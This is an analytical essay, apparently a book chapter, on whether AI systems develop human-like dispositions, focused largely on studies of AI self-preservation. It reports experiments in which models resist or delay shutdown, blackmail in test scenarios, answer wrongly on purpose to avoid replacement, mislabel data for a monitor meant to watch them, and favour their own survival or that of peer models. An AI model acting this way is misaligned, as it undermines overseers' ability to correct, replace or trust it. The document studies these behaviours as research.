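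The project cannot show whether upbringing would work without human genes, since all of the children had them. It does suggest that information is not enough. A child in an orphanage can watch adults talking and other children playing, but few of these children had an adult who reliably responded to them individually. A language model in pre-training is a more extreme case, because it receives an enormous record of human relationships and nobody responds to it at all. If it becomes considerate anyway, it probably does so in a different way from a child.

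### Was kindness an accident?

Yudkowsky and Soares think that a machine is unlikely to become truly kind by any route that developers now use. Their argument in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* (2025), part of the online supplement to their book, runs roughly as follows:

1. Our ancestors did better if others saw them as friendly and honest.
2. Natural selection had to produce this appearance with a small number of genes, and before people were clever enough to judge when a lie was safe.
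3. Under those limits, the simplest way to make people look like good friends was to make them good friends.
4. Gradient descent adjusts every weight directly, so it can store a vast number of separate patterns for when and how to seem friendly.
5. So even in the same surroundings, gradient descent would probably not arrive at real friendship or honesty.

In people, feelings for family, lovers and friends blurred together into a general goodwill. *Human Values Are Contingent* argues that evolution would probably not produce this goodwill again if it started over from something like a jellyfish. Evolution has not produced it in male lions, which routinely kill the cubs of other males. The paper also describes hypothetical aliens whose instincts track relatedness exactly, so that they feel much less loyalty to someone who shares 12.5% of their heredity than to someone who shares 50%. Such aliens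 might cooperate very well without ever developing kindness towards strangers.

The argument depends heavily on the fourth premise, and the experiments on insecure code give evidence both for and against it. Training on insecure code produced hostility that spread to unrelated conversations, which would be surprising if gradient descent stored a separate pattern for each situation. Yet mixing in ordinary helpful conversations mostly confined the hostility to contexts that resembled the code. Yudkowsky and Soares would predict something similar for kindness, with a model trained to be kind showing it mainly in contexts that resembled its training. Training can evidently produce either broad or narrow traits, depending on the examples.

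A second reply is that current systems do not have to discover kindness, because people already discovered it and wrote about it. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, points out that natural selection could never have made people want to spread their genes as such, since nobody had the concept until recently. A language model acquires concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early in training, so later training can build on them. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* makes the related point that developers choose which text a model learns from, much as breeders choose the conditions their animals live in, while nobody chose the conditions on the savannah where humans evolved.

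Carlsmith acknowledges that understanding honesty is different from being honest. He claims only that having the concept early makes it more likely to shape what the model wants. Human text also contains plenty of cruelty. A commenter in *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?* expects a model with only pre-training to reproduce the whole range of kindness on the internet, depending on the prompt.

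In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares discussed training a model only on the kind things that people have said. They wrote that nobody seemed to have tried this, and that the result would be a moving performance and nothing more. Tice and colleagues ran a loosely similar experiment, in which they added text about well-behaved AI to the training data. The benefit carried over to new situations, which is some evidence of a general disposition. But the model only had to choose between written options and sacrificed nothing by doing so, which leaves more room to doubt that it was kind.

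Carlsmith suspects that the motives of current models are stranger than their behaviour suggests. But he thinks a system can be safe without human motives, just as a program can classify pictures of cats reliably enough without seeing them as people do. He cares most that the system refuses to seize power when it could, and it might refuse for reasons no human has ever had.

### A mother and her baby

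At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton proposed giving AI systems something like maternal instincts, so that they would still care about people once they were more intelligent than people. He said he knew of only one case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, that of a baby and its mother. He admitted that he did not know how to give AI systems such instincts.

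Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist who created the ImageNet image collection, spoke at the same conference and disagreed with the framing. She wants AI that preserves people's dignity and their ability to decide for themselves. Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's chief executive, thought it wiser to aim for a collaborative relationship than to try to install human values. LeCun regarded the proposal as a special case of the built-in limits he already favoured.

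Li's worry is the most serious of these, because a good mother often overrules her child, for example by taking away scissors or setting a bedtime. She also expects the child to grow up and make its own decisions, whereas the machines in Hinton's proposal would stay ahead of us permanently. So the comparison supports the hope that a machine could protect people, but it gives little reason to think people would remain in charge.

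A baby's cry works on its mother because natural selection shaped both the cry and her response to it. The match is still imperfect. Small birds, for example, wear themselves out feeding a cuckoo chick several times their size. An AI's designer would have to specify what counts as a baby, a difficulty Byrnes illustrates with teddy bears. Caring does not require giving birth, however, since fathers and adoptive parents become devoted to children too. Yoshida and Man also trained agents that fed a hungry partner once the partner's hunger was added to their own drive. Feeding is a small part of what a mother does, but these agents did it without having evolved or given birth.

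### Fair shares

Economists measure sharing with games. In a public goods game, each player decides how many points to keep and how many to put into a common pool, which the experimenter enlarges and divides equally among the players. Suppose four players have 100 points each and the experimenter doubles the pool. If one player contributes all 100 of her points, she and the other three each receive 50 from her contribution, so she loses 50 while the group gains 100.

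In 2025 Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado had OpenAI models play a game of this kind. GPT-4o contributed 96% of the time, while o1, which had learned to reason at length before answering, contributed 20%. When Li and Shirado made GPT-4o work through five or six steps of reasoning first, it contributed about half as often as before. They compare this with some experiments in which people gave more when they decided quickly than when they stopped to calculate.

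The resemblance is suggestive, but GPT-4o and o1 also differ in their training, and o1 was trained mostly on problems with a correct answer. In textbooks, the "correct" answer for a selfish player in this game is to contribute nothing. GPT-4o may equally have learned, from other writing, that decent people share. Either way, a disposition to share that drops by about half after five or six steps of reasoning seems weaker than the sense of fairness that leads many people to turn down real money when they find the split insulting.

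Models differ from people in repeated games as well. Elif Akata, Eric Schulz and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4 did well in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. But after the other player betrayed it once, GPT-4 never cooperated again, even if that player cooperated in every later round. It was more forgiving when told that the other player might make mistakes.

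### Favouring one's own

Language models have also learned to favour "us" over "them". In a study published in 2025, Tiancheng Hu, Yara Kyrychenko and colleagues had 77 models complete sentences that began "We are" or "They are". The "We are" sentences were much more likely to be positive, and the "They are" sentences much more likely to be negative. Nearly all models with only pre-training showed this pattern, as did some that had been further trained as assistants. Further training on posts by political partisans strengthened the pattern, while filtering hostile and self-praising sentences out of those posts weakened it.

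This is fairly direct evidence that the bias comes from human text. It does not show that a model has a group of its own, because a model that continues "We are" is writing as whoever might have begun the sentence.

In 2025, Steven Lehr, Mina Cikara and Mahzarin Banaji asked four widely used models to pair words with the names of AI systems, companies and chief executives. The models strongly associated good words with themselves and with the company that made them. This preference vanished when the researchers used the programming interface, where the models often could not identify themselves. When the researchers told models that they were a competitor, they favoured the competitor. The favouritism also appeared in more practical tasks, such as judging job candidates.

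The preference therefore depended on what a model took itself to be, as in Hao and Ho's experiments on shutdown. A person's loyalty can shift in the same way, since Tajfel's schoolboys favoured their own group when all they had been given was a label. Presumably, though, the boys cared how they themselves fared, and their loyalty to a group had developed from that concern. The models may simply have learned that people speak well of whatever they call "I" and "we".

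Walter Laurito and colleagues found in 2025 that language models choosing between products, research papers or films preferred those described by a language model, and did so more often than human judges. This could be loyalty to their own kind, but it could also be a taste for a familiar style, which requires no sense of self. An experimenter could test this by having people write in that style and telling the models truthfully who wrote each text.

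### Leaders among drawing programs

Status requires at least a small society. *Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks* (Auber, 2026) describes experiments in which 9 to 25 language-model agents drew together on a shared canvas for about an hour. Each agent controlled a 20-by-20-pixel square and could see the whole canvas. No agent had a special role in the drawing, and nobody told them what the picture should look like.

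With no further rules, each agent drew something elaborate and ignored the others. Auber then set a word limit for describing the canvas, and any agent that could not describe all of it within the limit had to copy a neighbour. Shared shapes began to appear, and some agents were copied more than others. In a third version, the agents aimed for pictures that were hard to produce by chance but easy to describe, and together they turned an oval and a cat-like shape into a cat drinking milk.

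The clearest hierarchy appeared in the fourth version, where the agents also predicted how the canvas would change. The system ranked them by accuracy and showed everyone the ranking. Other agents copied the best predictors, which made the canvas easier for those leaders to predict. This kept them at the top until a new pattern started elsewhere and other agents took the lead.

The evidence does not support Auber's conclusion that such systems are stratified "without any human contribution". The agents had no bodies, hunger or personal history, but they ran on a model trained on human writing, which is full of advice to follow whoever has been right before. People also wrote the instruction to copy, designed the ranking and built the mechanism for following. Auber considers whether the ranking created the hierarchy, and replies that some agents had more imitators before any ranking existed.

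That earlier inequality may simply result from the agents' positions. If nine agents occupy a three-by-three grid and each copies a randomly chosen neighbour, counting only squares that share a side, the agent in the middle will average twice as many imitators as an agent in a corner for as long as they keep their places. Auber says the experiments did not control for position.

Replacing the language models with simple programs that copy accurate predictors would be a useful test. If the same hierarchy formed, human text would not be necessary for it, and the claim would be right for the less interesting reason that copying concentrates attention. If it did not form, the language models' training on human text would be the likely cause of their hierarchy.

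The experiment would not have produced status-seeking in either case. The agents at the top had followers, but Auber notes that none of them tried to get any. Researchers could test for a drive for status by letting agents use part of their computing allowance to attract attention, with no benefit to the drawing, and seeing whether any did.

### Could a robot be religious?

Religion involves most of the dispositions in this section, so it helps show how many features of human life a single disposition may depend on. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, became convinced that the company's chatbot LaMDA was a person after it told him that it was spiritual and afraid of being turned off. The theologian Marius Dorobantu argues that such talk reproduces only the top layer of religion.

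He relies on the anthropologist Robin Dunbar, who thinks religion developed in two stages. For most of human history it consisted mainly of rituals such as dancing together in a trance. Moving in time with others releases endorphins, the body's own painkillers, which helped bind small groups together. Doctrines about particular gods came much later, when people settled in large communities. Dunbar estimates that a person can keep track of about 150 relationships, and shared beliefs allowed people to trust strangers far beyond that number. The older rituals survive alongside the doctrines, in singing, fasting and feasting.

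Dorobantu thinks science fiction is usually wrong to show robots becoming religious by wondering who made them. If Dunbar is right, human religion grew out of pain, crowding and the limits of memory, and a robot need not have any of these problems. It might also think thousands of times faster than a person and be able to inspect its own workings, so it would have less of the uncertainty about itself that Dorobantu considers important to religion. He finds religious robots more plausible on theological grounds than on evolutionary ones, since a God who seeks out persons might take an interest in artificial ones.

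He concludes that authentic religion requires a being that feels. The argument also applies to religious behaviour, though less decisively. A language model can write a prayer for any occasion, but a religious person also prays when nobody has asked, keeps a fast when it is inconvenient and attends services every week. Dunbar's account explains what sustains these habits in people, and nothing in a chatbot obviously corresponds to it.

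Something else might have the same effect. Large numbers of AI agents that deal with strangers also need grounds for trust, and a shared creed could provide them, though checking one another's records would often be easier. In early 2026, agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, produced scriptures for a lobster-themed faith called Crustafarianism. Nobody knows how much their owners prompted them, and writing scripture would be the easiest part of founding a religion for a language model. It would be more impressive if the agents kept up an observance that hindered their other goals, and did so long after people had stopped watching.

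## Three explanations of self-preservation in AI systems

Researchers have run many more tests of self-preservation than of religious behaviour, partly because an agent might resist when people need to switch it off. An agent that resists may have a drive to survive. It may instead be imitating a character who wants to survive, as the persona selection model would predict. Or it may pursue survival only as an instrumental goal, because surviving helps it to achieve something else.

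A man in a soldier's uniform may keep his head down because he is afraid, because he is acting in a war film, or because he has a message to deliver. All three men behave the same way until circumstances change. Once the message is delivered, the messenger has no more reason to hide, but the frightened man still does, and the actor follows the script.

### What each explanation predicts

Researchers can change an agent's goal, the wording used to describe its situation, or the stakes. The table shows how each change should affect an agent that would otherwise resist shutdown.

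| Reason for resisting | The agent has finished its task | Plainer words describe the same facts | The agent faces deletion, not a pause that would stop its task just as surely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to survive | Still resists | No change | Resists more |
| Imitation of a character | Resists if the character would | Resists less | Resists more if deletion makes a more dramatic story |
| Instrumental goal | Stops resisting | No change | No change |

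Real cases can combine the three explanations. HAL 9000 kills astronauts partly to protect his mission, so a model that imitated HAL would appear to reason from its goals. A weak drive may give way to a clear order, as a soldier's fear often does. An agent with plans beyond its current task has a stronger instrumental reason to avoid deletion than to avoid a pause. A single test therefore seldom shows which explanation is right, though several together can favour one.

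### How a goal can give a reason to survive

The instrumental argument goes back to a 2008 paper by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a widely quoted version in 2012. Bostrom argues that some things make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so agents with very different goals have reason to seek them. Staying in operation is the standard example. Omohundro called such tendencies drives, but they are not drives in the sense used here, because the agent wants survival only as a means to its goal.

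Suppose a task is worth 10 to an agent, and there is a 0.3 chance that someone will switch it off before it finishes. If the agent accepts this risk, it can expect

0.7 × 10 = 7

If the system loses 1 by preventing the shutdown, it gets 10 − 1 = 9, which is better than the average of 7 it gets by accepting the risk. If it loses 4, it gets 6 and does better to accept the risk. In general, for a task worth V and a chance p of shutdown, the system does better with certain prevention when it loses less than p × V, which is 3 in this example.

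The calculation depends on what the agent values, not on whether it has a body or an evolutionary past. Suppose the agent also cares about obeying people who want it to stop, and counts disobedience as a loss of 3. If shutdown is easy to prevent, preventing it then yields 9 − 3 = 6, so the agent does better to accept it. If the agent has already finished its task, it has nothing left to protect, and preventing shutdown isn't worth any effort. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) proposes giving an AI system the goal of being shut down. That reverses the incentive, although such a system might manipulate people into switching it off.

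A request to stop is also evidence, as Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out. People often switch off a machine because something has gone wrong. Suppose they would do so in exactly the 30% of cases where the agent has misunderstood its task and would do harm worth −20 by carrying on. Accepting shutdown still yields 7, but preventing it at a cost of 1 now yields

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 − 1 = 0

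This works only if the agent cares about the harm and admits that it may be mistaken. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed in 2017 that an agent certain of its objective has a reason to disable its off switch unless the person in charge is perfectly rational.

Thorstad uses the point about requests against a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Thornley proved that, under six assumptions, an agent will reliably prevent its shutdown if it prefers what it expects to happen when it keeps running. One assumption is that the agent cares only about what follows, not about whether it has interfered with the off switch. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, who would rather eat something disgusting than leave it but drops it when told to. An agent that cares about people's wishes may likewise prefer to keep running and still stop on request.

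Other theorists have tried to show that most possible goals favour survival. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a version of this for idealised agents, using the fact that shutdown rules out every other outcome. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar developed the idea in 2023. They start with any set of rewards that makes shutdown the best choice, and swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to. A patient enough agent then does better by avoiding shutdown. If there are many such states, every goal that favours shutdown has many counterparts that favour avoiding it. So if training left all of these goals equally likely, the agent would probably avoid shutdown in a new situation.

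Thorstad rejects the assumption that all possible goals are equally likely. Someone who has learned not to steal will probably leave an unattended albino snake alone, even though the situation is new and they could do many other things with the snake. Language models also learn general concepts that carry over to new cases. Counting possible goals is therefore a poor way to predict which goals training will produce.

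A machine can still learn to prolong its own activity from reward alone. In a simple grid game that Thorstad describes, an agent collects coins and can press a button that makes the game last longer. Agents trained with standard reinforcement learning often learn to press the button, because a longer game lets them reach more coins. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents to have no preference between a short game and a long one. Those agents chose between the two at random, so they sometimes missed coins they could have collected.

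### Hinton and his critics

In a lecture in July 2025, Geoffrey Hinton described a chatbot that had copied itself to another server after learning that a different version would replace it. He concluded that it "really doesn't want to be shut down". Quanta Magazine compared his story with transcripts of such a test by Apollo Research. The researchers had instructed the model to achieve its goal "at all cost" and told it that nothing else mattered. Hinton said he had relied on a paragraph in Anthropic's published description of Claude 4.

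The instruction removes most of the evidence for a drive to survive, but it does not count against the instrumental explanation, which assumes that the agent has a goal. It also makes the test a poor guide to ordinary use, because an agent that believes nothing else matters lacks the competing values that might have stopped it from resisting. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) classifies Apollo's test as "strongly nudged", and as a test more of what models can do than of what they tend to do.

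Hinton defended his conclusion with the instrumental argument. He told Quanta that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can set itself subgoals will realise that it has to survive to achieve the goals people gave it. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, replied that people do not behave this way. Someone fetching a cup of coffee does not start accumulating the world's resources or make sure that nobody can stop them.

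Mitchell is right about the errand. A person fetching coffee looks both ways before crossing the road, because that takes a second and prevents a disaster. They don't hire bodyguards, because the coffee is worth little and they care about other things. Her example is therefore evidence against the idea that every goal leads to extreme measures. It doesn't show that an agent would skip easy precautions, and resisting shutdown may be very easy for an agent that controls a computer.

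Di Paolo disagrees with Hinton more fundamentally, arguing that a system that really cared would care about existing first. If so, survival has to be its core goal and cannot be derived from another one. Quanta treats this as a refutation of Hinton, but Hinton was predicting what an agent will do, not whether it cares. Their views do differ in one practical case, where an agent must sacrifice itself to complete its task. It should do so if it values survival only as a means, and refuse if survival is its core goal.

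Heylighen objects that no agent could compute the plans that the instrumental argument requires. A chess player with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns faces roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe, and real life has no fixed list of moves. A machine trying to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to consider hurricanes, termites, sunspots and software bugs as well as every human being. Its solutions would also interfere with one another. For example, replacing wood with metal keeps out termites but increases the risk of rust.

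This argument is much weaker if the machine only deals with the obstacle in front of it instead of trying to remove all possible obstacles. Chess programs beat the best human players without examining every sequence of moves. Similarly, an agent that reads that it will be shut down in an hour can respond without considering unrelated threats such as termites. Heylighen himself says that language models avoid the explosion of possibilities by choosing steps that seem plausible from what people have written, and people with a job to finish often try not to be interrupted. He expects the ethical norms in the same writing to rule out harmful steps. He may be right, but that depends on what models learn rather than on limits to what they can compute.

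The philosopher Maarten Boudry argues in Human Progress that chess programs do not resist being unplugged, even just before checkmate, because their goal applies only within the game. He thinks developers should give every AI system a similarly conditional goal, to pursue only while it is running and always subject to further instructions. If they succeeded, the system would have no incentive to continue after a request to stop. But a chess program's only options are chess moves, so it could not resist being unplugged, whatever its goal was. An agent with tools has more options, and developers cannot simply write a condition into its weights.

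Training AI systems for difficult work may make them more likely to resist interruption. *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, another part of the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that an AI system is unlikely to solve a problem such as ageing if it gives up easily, so companies will push their systems to become more persistent. A persistent system need not feel determined, just as the program Deep Blue needed no passion for chess. Training might even turn staying in operation from an instrumental goal into a drive, something the system values for its own sake, much as natural selection gave people their drives.

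### Starving agents and a poisoned path

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, August 2025) describes an experiment that put survival directly in conflict with a task. The simulated world was based on Sugarscape, a classic model of agents that compete for food. The agents ran on eight language models and lived on a 30-by-30 grid. Each move used 2 units of energy, and standing still for a turn used 1. Agents could gather energy, share it, reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy, and they died if they ran out. The researchers explained these rules in the prompt but did not tell the agents to survive.

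In the scarcity test, two agents began side by side with 20 units of energy each, and the world contained no other energy. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3% of trials. The researchers then added one sentence telling the agent it was a player in a simulation game. GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%.

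The percentages are less precise than they look, because they probably come from only six trials per condition. Masumori and Ikegami do not give the number of trials, but every figure is a multiple of one sixth, and the standard deviations for sharing also fit six trials. GPT-4o therefore seems to have attacked in five of six trials without the extra sentence and in one of six with it. If the sentence made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear about 8% of the time.

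Masumori and Ikegami interpret GPT-4o's change as a sign of a genuine survival instinct, because the model became less aggressive when told it was playing a game. But that sentence both made the threat unreal, which should weaken a survival drive, and changed the kind of text the model was continuing, which should affect a model that is imitating human writing. The prompt also asked each agent to describe its "thoughts and feelings", which invites the model to play a character. The instrumental explanation is less useful here because the agents had no task that dying would interrupt.

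In the poison test, the researchers did give each agent a task, which was to go north and collect a treasure within 20 steps. The way was safe in one version and crossed a poisoned area in the other, where the prompt warned that an agent that stepped on the poison would die soon. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro obeyed every time in both versions. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku always obeyed when the way was safe, but in only 33.3% of trials when it was poisoned. GPT-4o mini also obeyed in 33.3% of the dangerous trials, but it obeyed in only 50% of the safe ones, a difference of one trial in six.

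This case separates survival as a means from survival as a core goal. An agent that wanted only the treasure would gain nothing by staying alive on the near side of the poison. The models that always crossed behaved as if the task came first, while the refusals of the other three better fit a survival drive or an imitated character. But the word "soon" is vague, and an agent that expected to die before reaching the treasure would have had no reason to set out.

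Masumori and Ikegami attribute the behaviour to training on human text, which is full of reasoning about how to survive. That is plausible, but it cannot explain why five models never attacked, since they had presumably learned from similar text. Post-training probably accounts for some of the difference.

Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* (September 2026) describes Emergence World, a later and much longer simulation. The company Emergence observes groups of language-model agents for weeks or months and supplies them with live news and weather. Some agents went on crime sprees. The researchers think the agents had time to develop distinct personalities. Long runs are more like ordinary use than a six-trial test is. But in a busy artificial society it is hard to tell whether an agent stole to survive, to finish a job, or because it was continuing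 a crime story, so experiments that change one thing at a time are more informative.

### Taking the task away

In the best-known shutdown experiment, being shut down would have kept models from finishing a task, which gave them a reason to resist that didn't involve fear. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues asked 13 models to solve a series of mathematics problems and told them partway through that their next request for a problem would shut them down. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown and continued working in 88% to 95% of trials. When the researchers told them in advance to allow a shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% only when the researchers told it that shutdown had priority over everything else.

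A Google DeepMind team investigated the cause in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, using Gemini 2.5 Pro and a similar set of problems. They counted any response other than immediate compliance as a failure, even a brief look around the computer. By this standard, Gemini complied in 7% of runs when it had no warning and in 84% when the user had told it to allow shutdown. In the remaining 16%, its written reasoning referred to the unfinished problems or the risk of losing its answers. When the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority, it complied in all 1,000 runs.

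The team then told Gemini that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. Gemini still complied in all 1,000 runs. In another version, the team used the original instructions but asked it to shut down only after it had submitted its answers, and it again complied every time. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in 500 runs of each version.

If Gemini had a strong drive to survive, it should have resisted being replaced, and it should have kept resisting shutdown after the mathematics was finished. Gemini did neither, which fits the instrumental explanation, because an agent with no work left has nothing to gain from resisting. Schlatter and colleagues also attribute the resistance to unfinished work. Gemini could still have a weak drive that gives way to clear instructions, which this test could miss. Its reasoning also often included speculation that the shutdown message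 was part of a puzzle.

One commenter on the results argued that they do not make the instrumental argument less worrying. An explicit order may override a model's reasoning that avoiding shutdown would help, but nobody can write an order for every harmful shortcut. Another commenter distinguished a narrow form of instrumental reasoning, in which a model avoids shutdown because it would interrupt a particular task, from a general tendency toward self-preservation that reinforcement learning might produce. The experiment supports the narrow form and gives little evidence of the general tendency.

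Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues looked for instrumental behaviour in more ordinary office work. Ten models each did seven tasks on a computer, such as finishing a set of analyses before their machine was due to shut down. Every task had an official procedure and a shortcut that the rules usually prohibited. Some shortcuts involved resisting shutdown, and others involved taking another team's resources. The models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of these.

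Zhang and colleagues varied one condition at a time. When they blocked the official procedure, so that only the shortcut would complete the task, the rate rose by 15.7 percentage points. Stressing that success was critical had no comparable effect, and neither did a notice that the agent would be permanently terminated. If the models had acted from fear, they should have responded to that notice, but they responded mainly to whether the shortcut was necessary, as the instrumental explanation predicts. However, most of the shortcuts would have served the task without keeping the agent alive, so the result is stronger evidence about instrumental reasoning in general than about survival.

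### Raising and lowering the stakes

Results for newer models are less clear. Zhang and colleagues ran 15 models, including Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5, through 142 scenarios in which a simulated person asked the agent to make a decision about itself. The agents showed self-preservation in 26.4% of 6,944 runs, counting protests and delays as well as refusals. In 70% of those self-preservation cases, the step the person needed never happened. Rates of self-preservation ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

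The researchers reduced one pressure at a time in 12 scenarios to see which ones mattered. Lowering the stakes had the largest effect. When the agent faced a restricted mode instead of permanent deletion, the share of runs in which it blocked the outcome fell from 24% to 12%. This drop alone does not rule out the instrumental explanation, since a restricted agent might still get some of its work done.

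When the stakes were lower, the share of runs in which an agent resisted and cited its own fate fell from 10% to 3%, while the share in which it resisted and cited the task stayed at 12%. When the researchers instead made the work less likely to fail without the agent, the share citing the task fell to about 6% and the share citing the agent's fate did not change. The two kinds of reason responded to different changes, which suggests that they have at least partly different causes, even though a model's stated reason may not be its real one.

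Pairs of nearly identical scenarios also indicate that much of what looks like self-preservation is an effort to protect work or people. When a user asked a coding agent to uninstall itself and delete its memory, the agent resisted in 10% of runs. It resisted in 54% when the memory also held a free clinic's only copy of some notes. In another pair, a cost cut would remove either the agent or an ordinary software tool. Agents objected at least as often to the tool's removal (64% of runs) as to their own (51%).

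Some self-preserving behaviour does not seem to protect a task. Agents that took a short knowledge test gave wrong answers on purpose in 24% of runs when a high score would lead to them being replaced and their weights deleted, and in 5% when the score had no such consequence. Agents that labelled data for a monitoring tool mislabelled deceptive examples in 21% of cases when the tool would monitor the agents themselves, compared with 7% when it would monitor another agent or a human employee.

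The instrumental explanation accounts for much of the resistance in these scenarios, but not all of it. The rest could come from a drive or from imitation. The results are some evidence against the simplest version of imitation, in which an agent resists because the text reads like a drama. Changing how dramatically the scenario described the consequences did not reduce the number of cases in which agents cited their own fate. Lowering the stakes was the only change that did.

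### Whose survival?

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini et al., 2026) reports that models can favor whichever system the prompt tells them they are. The study gave 23 models the test scores of two AI systems, one already in use and one slightly better candidate, and asked whether to upgrade. Each model decided twice, once as the system in use and once as the candidate. If models had a drive to keep themselves in existence, it should protect the system that is actually running, whatever role the prompt assigns.

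An unbiased model would give the same answer in both versions of a scenario, but 13 of the 23 models favoured their assigned role in both versions in more than 40% of 1,000 scenarios. They cited the cost and risk of switching when they were the system in use, but dismissed the same concerns when they were the candidate. The rate ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a non-reasoning version of Grok 4. It was highest when the candidate was only slightly better, and lower when the prompt described the successor as a continuation of the present system.

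Both roles were fictional, so a drive to preserve the real model would have had nothing to protect in either one. The models seem instead to have argued for whichever role they were given, much as Hao and Ho's models protected whatever they had learned to call "I". Reasoning before answering reduced the bias, from 76.6% to 33.2% in two versions of Qwen3-30B. If models favoured themselves because they had worked out that survival serves their goals, more reasoning should have helped them reach that conclusion.

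Fortune (2026) reports that University of California researchers found that AI models also act to preserve other models, a behavior they call peer preservation. A drive for its own survival doesn't explain why a model would do this, and an instrumental goal explains it only if the other model is useful. The researchers suggest that the models may have learned from human data how people protect those they love, or even strangers, or that they may have a general aversion to harming other agents. Either would be a human-like disposition other than a fear of death.

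The way researchers ask the question can encourage imitation. *Survive at All Costs* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) prompts a model for both the "superficial thoughts" it would show to users and the "true inner thoughts" that nobody will ever know. In thrillers, characters with secret thoughts are often scheming, and a model trained on such stories may imitate them. Boudry has a similar complaint about the blackmail test. He says the emails point so plainly towards blackmail that any other ending would have surprised him. The finding that steering towards desperation increases blackmail does not rebut this complaint, because the model could be playing a desperate character.

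If models were only continuing a story, however, it should make little difference whether they believed the story was real. Zhang and colleagues report that in the original blackmail experiments, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it stated that it was a test. It may have blackmailed less often in the latter because it thought someone was checking. But when Zhang and colleagues told agents that they were in an evaluation, the rate of self-preservation fell only from 68% to 60%.

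## Selection and learning without human data

A language model that threatens or pleads may be imitating something a person wrote. Systems that have never received human text can't do this, so they are the clearest test of whether human-like dispositions have to come from people. If such a system hides food from rivals or helps its relatives, neither human evolution nor human writing is necessary for that behaviour. Selection among machines or a reward that someone chose may still be necessary.

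The simulated agents that fed a hungry partner learned without human text, but their designers had made the partner's hunger part of the reward. A behaviour that nobody directly rewarded is more informative.

### Robots that go home to recharge

Researchers in evolutionary robotics breed robots much as farmers breed cattle. Each robot has a small neural network and an artificial genome that lists the strengths of the network's connections. The first genomes are random, so the first robots move aimlessly. The researchers score every robot on a task, copy the genomes of the best ones with random changes, and repeat this for hundreds of generations.

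*Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (Floreano and Keller, 2010) describes robots that developed something like hunger. Each robot drove around a dark arena on a simulated battery that lasted 50 steps. The battery recharged instantly when the robot drove over a black patch in one corner, the nest. A run lasted 150 steps, so a robot had to recharge at least twice to keep moving throughout. Robots were scored on how fast they drove and how far they stayed from the walls, with no points for recharging. After 200 generations, the best robots explored widely, returned to the nest with about 10% of their charge remaining, and set off again immediately.

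Recharging helped a robot to score, so this resembles the instrumental route to self-preservation, but the robot did not infer that it needed power. Robots that ran out scored badly and left fewer descendants, so selection produced a network that returns to the nest when the battery is low. A hungry person walking to the kitchen is responding to a similar trigger in a similar way. The resemblance goes no further, because the researchers had provided a battery gauge, a nest and a lamp to find it by, and there is no reason to think the robot would have avoided other dangers, such as a flight of stairs.

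### Misleading lights

In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) bred robots that came to mislead one another. Groups of ten robots searched a square arena, three metres wide, for food. The food and a source of poison both glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only from very close. Every twentieth of a second, a robot gained a point if it was at the food and lost one if it was at the poison. Only eight robots could fit around the food. Each robot could also turn on a blue light, without penalty, that the others could see.

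The researchers simulated 100 colonies for 500 generations and repeated this 20 times under each of four conditions. The conditions varied whether the robots in a colony were clones or unrelated, and whether the researchers bred from the best individuals or the best colonies. When they bred clones from the best colonies, the robots evolved to signal near the food in 12 of the 20 populations and near the poison in the other 8. The populations that signalled near the food scored about 260 on average, against 197 for those that signalled near the poison.

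Unrelated robots bred for individual success, by contrast, tended to shine their lights when they were far from the food. This happened in all 20 populations, and in 17 of them robots still approached blue light. These colonies did worse than colonies whose lights the researchers had disabled.

Floreano and colleagues suggest how this came about. Early robots flashed at random, but because they gathered at the food, there was more blue light there. Robots that approached blue light therefore found food sooner and left more descendants. Once most robots approached blue light, a robot could reduce the crowd at the food by shining its own light elsewhere.

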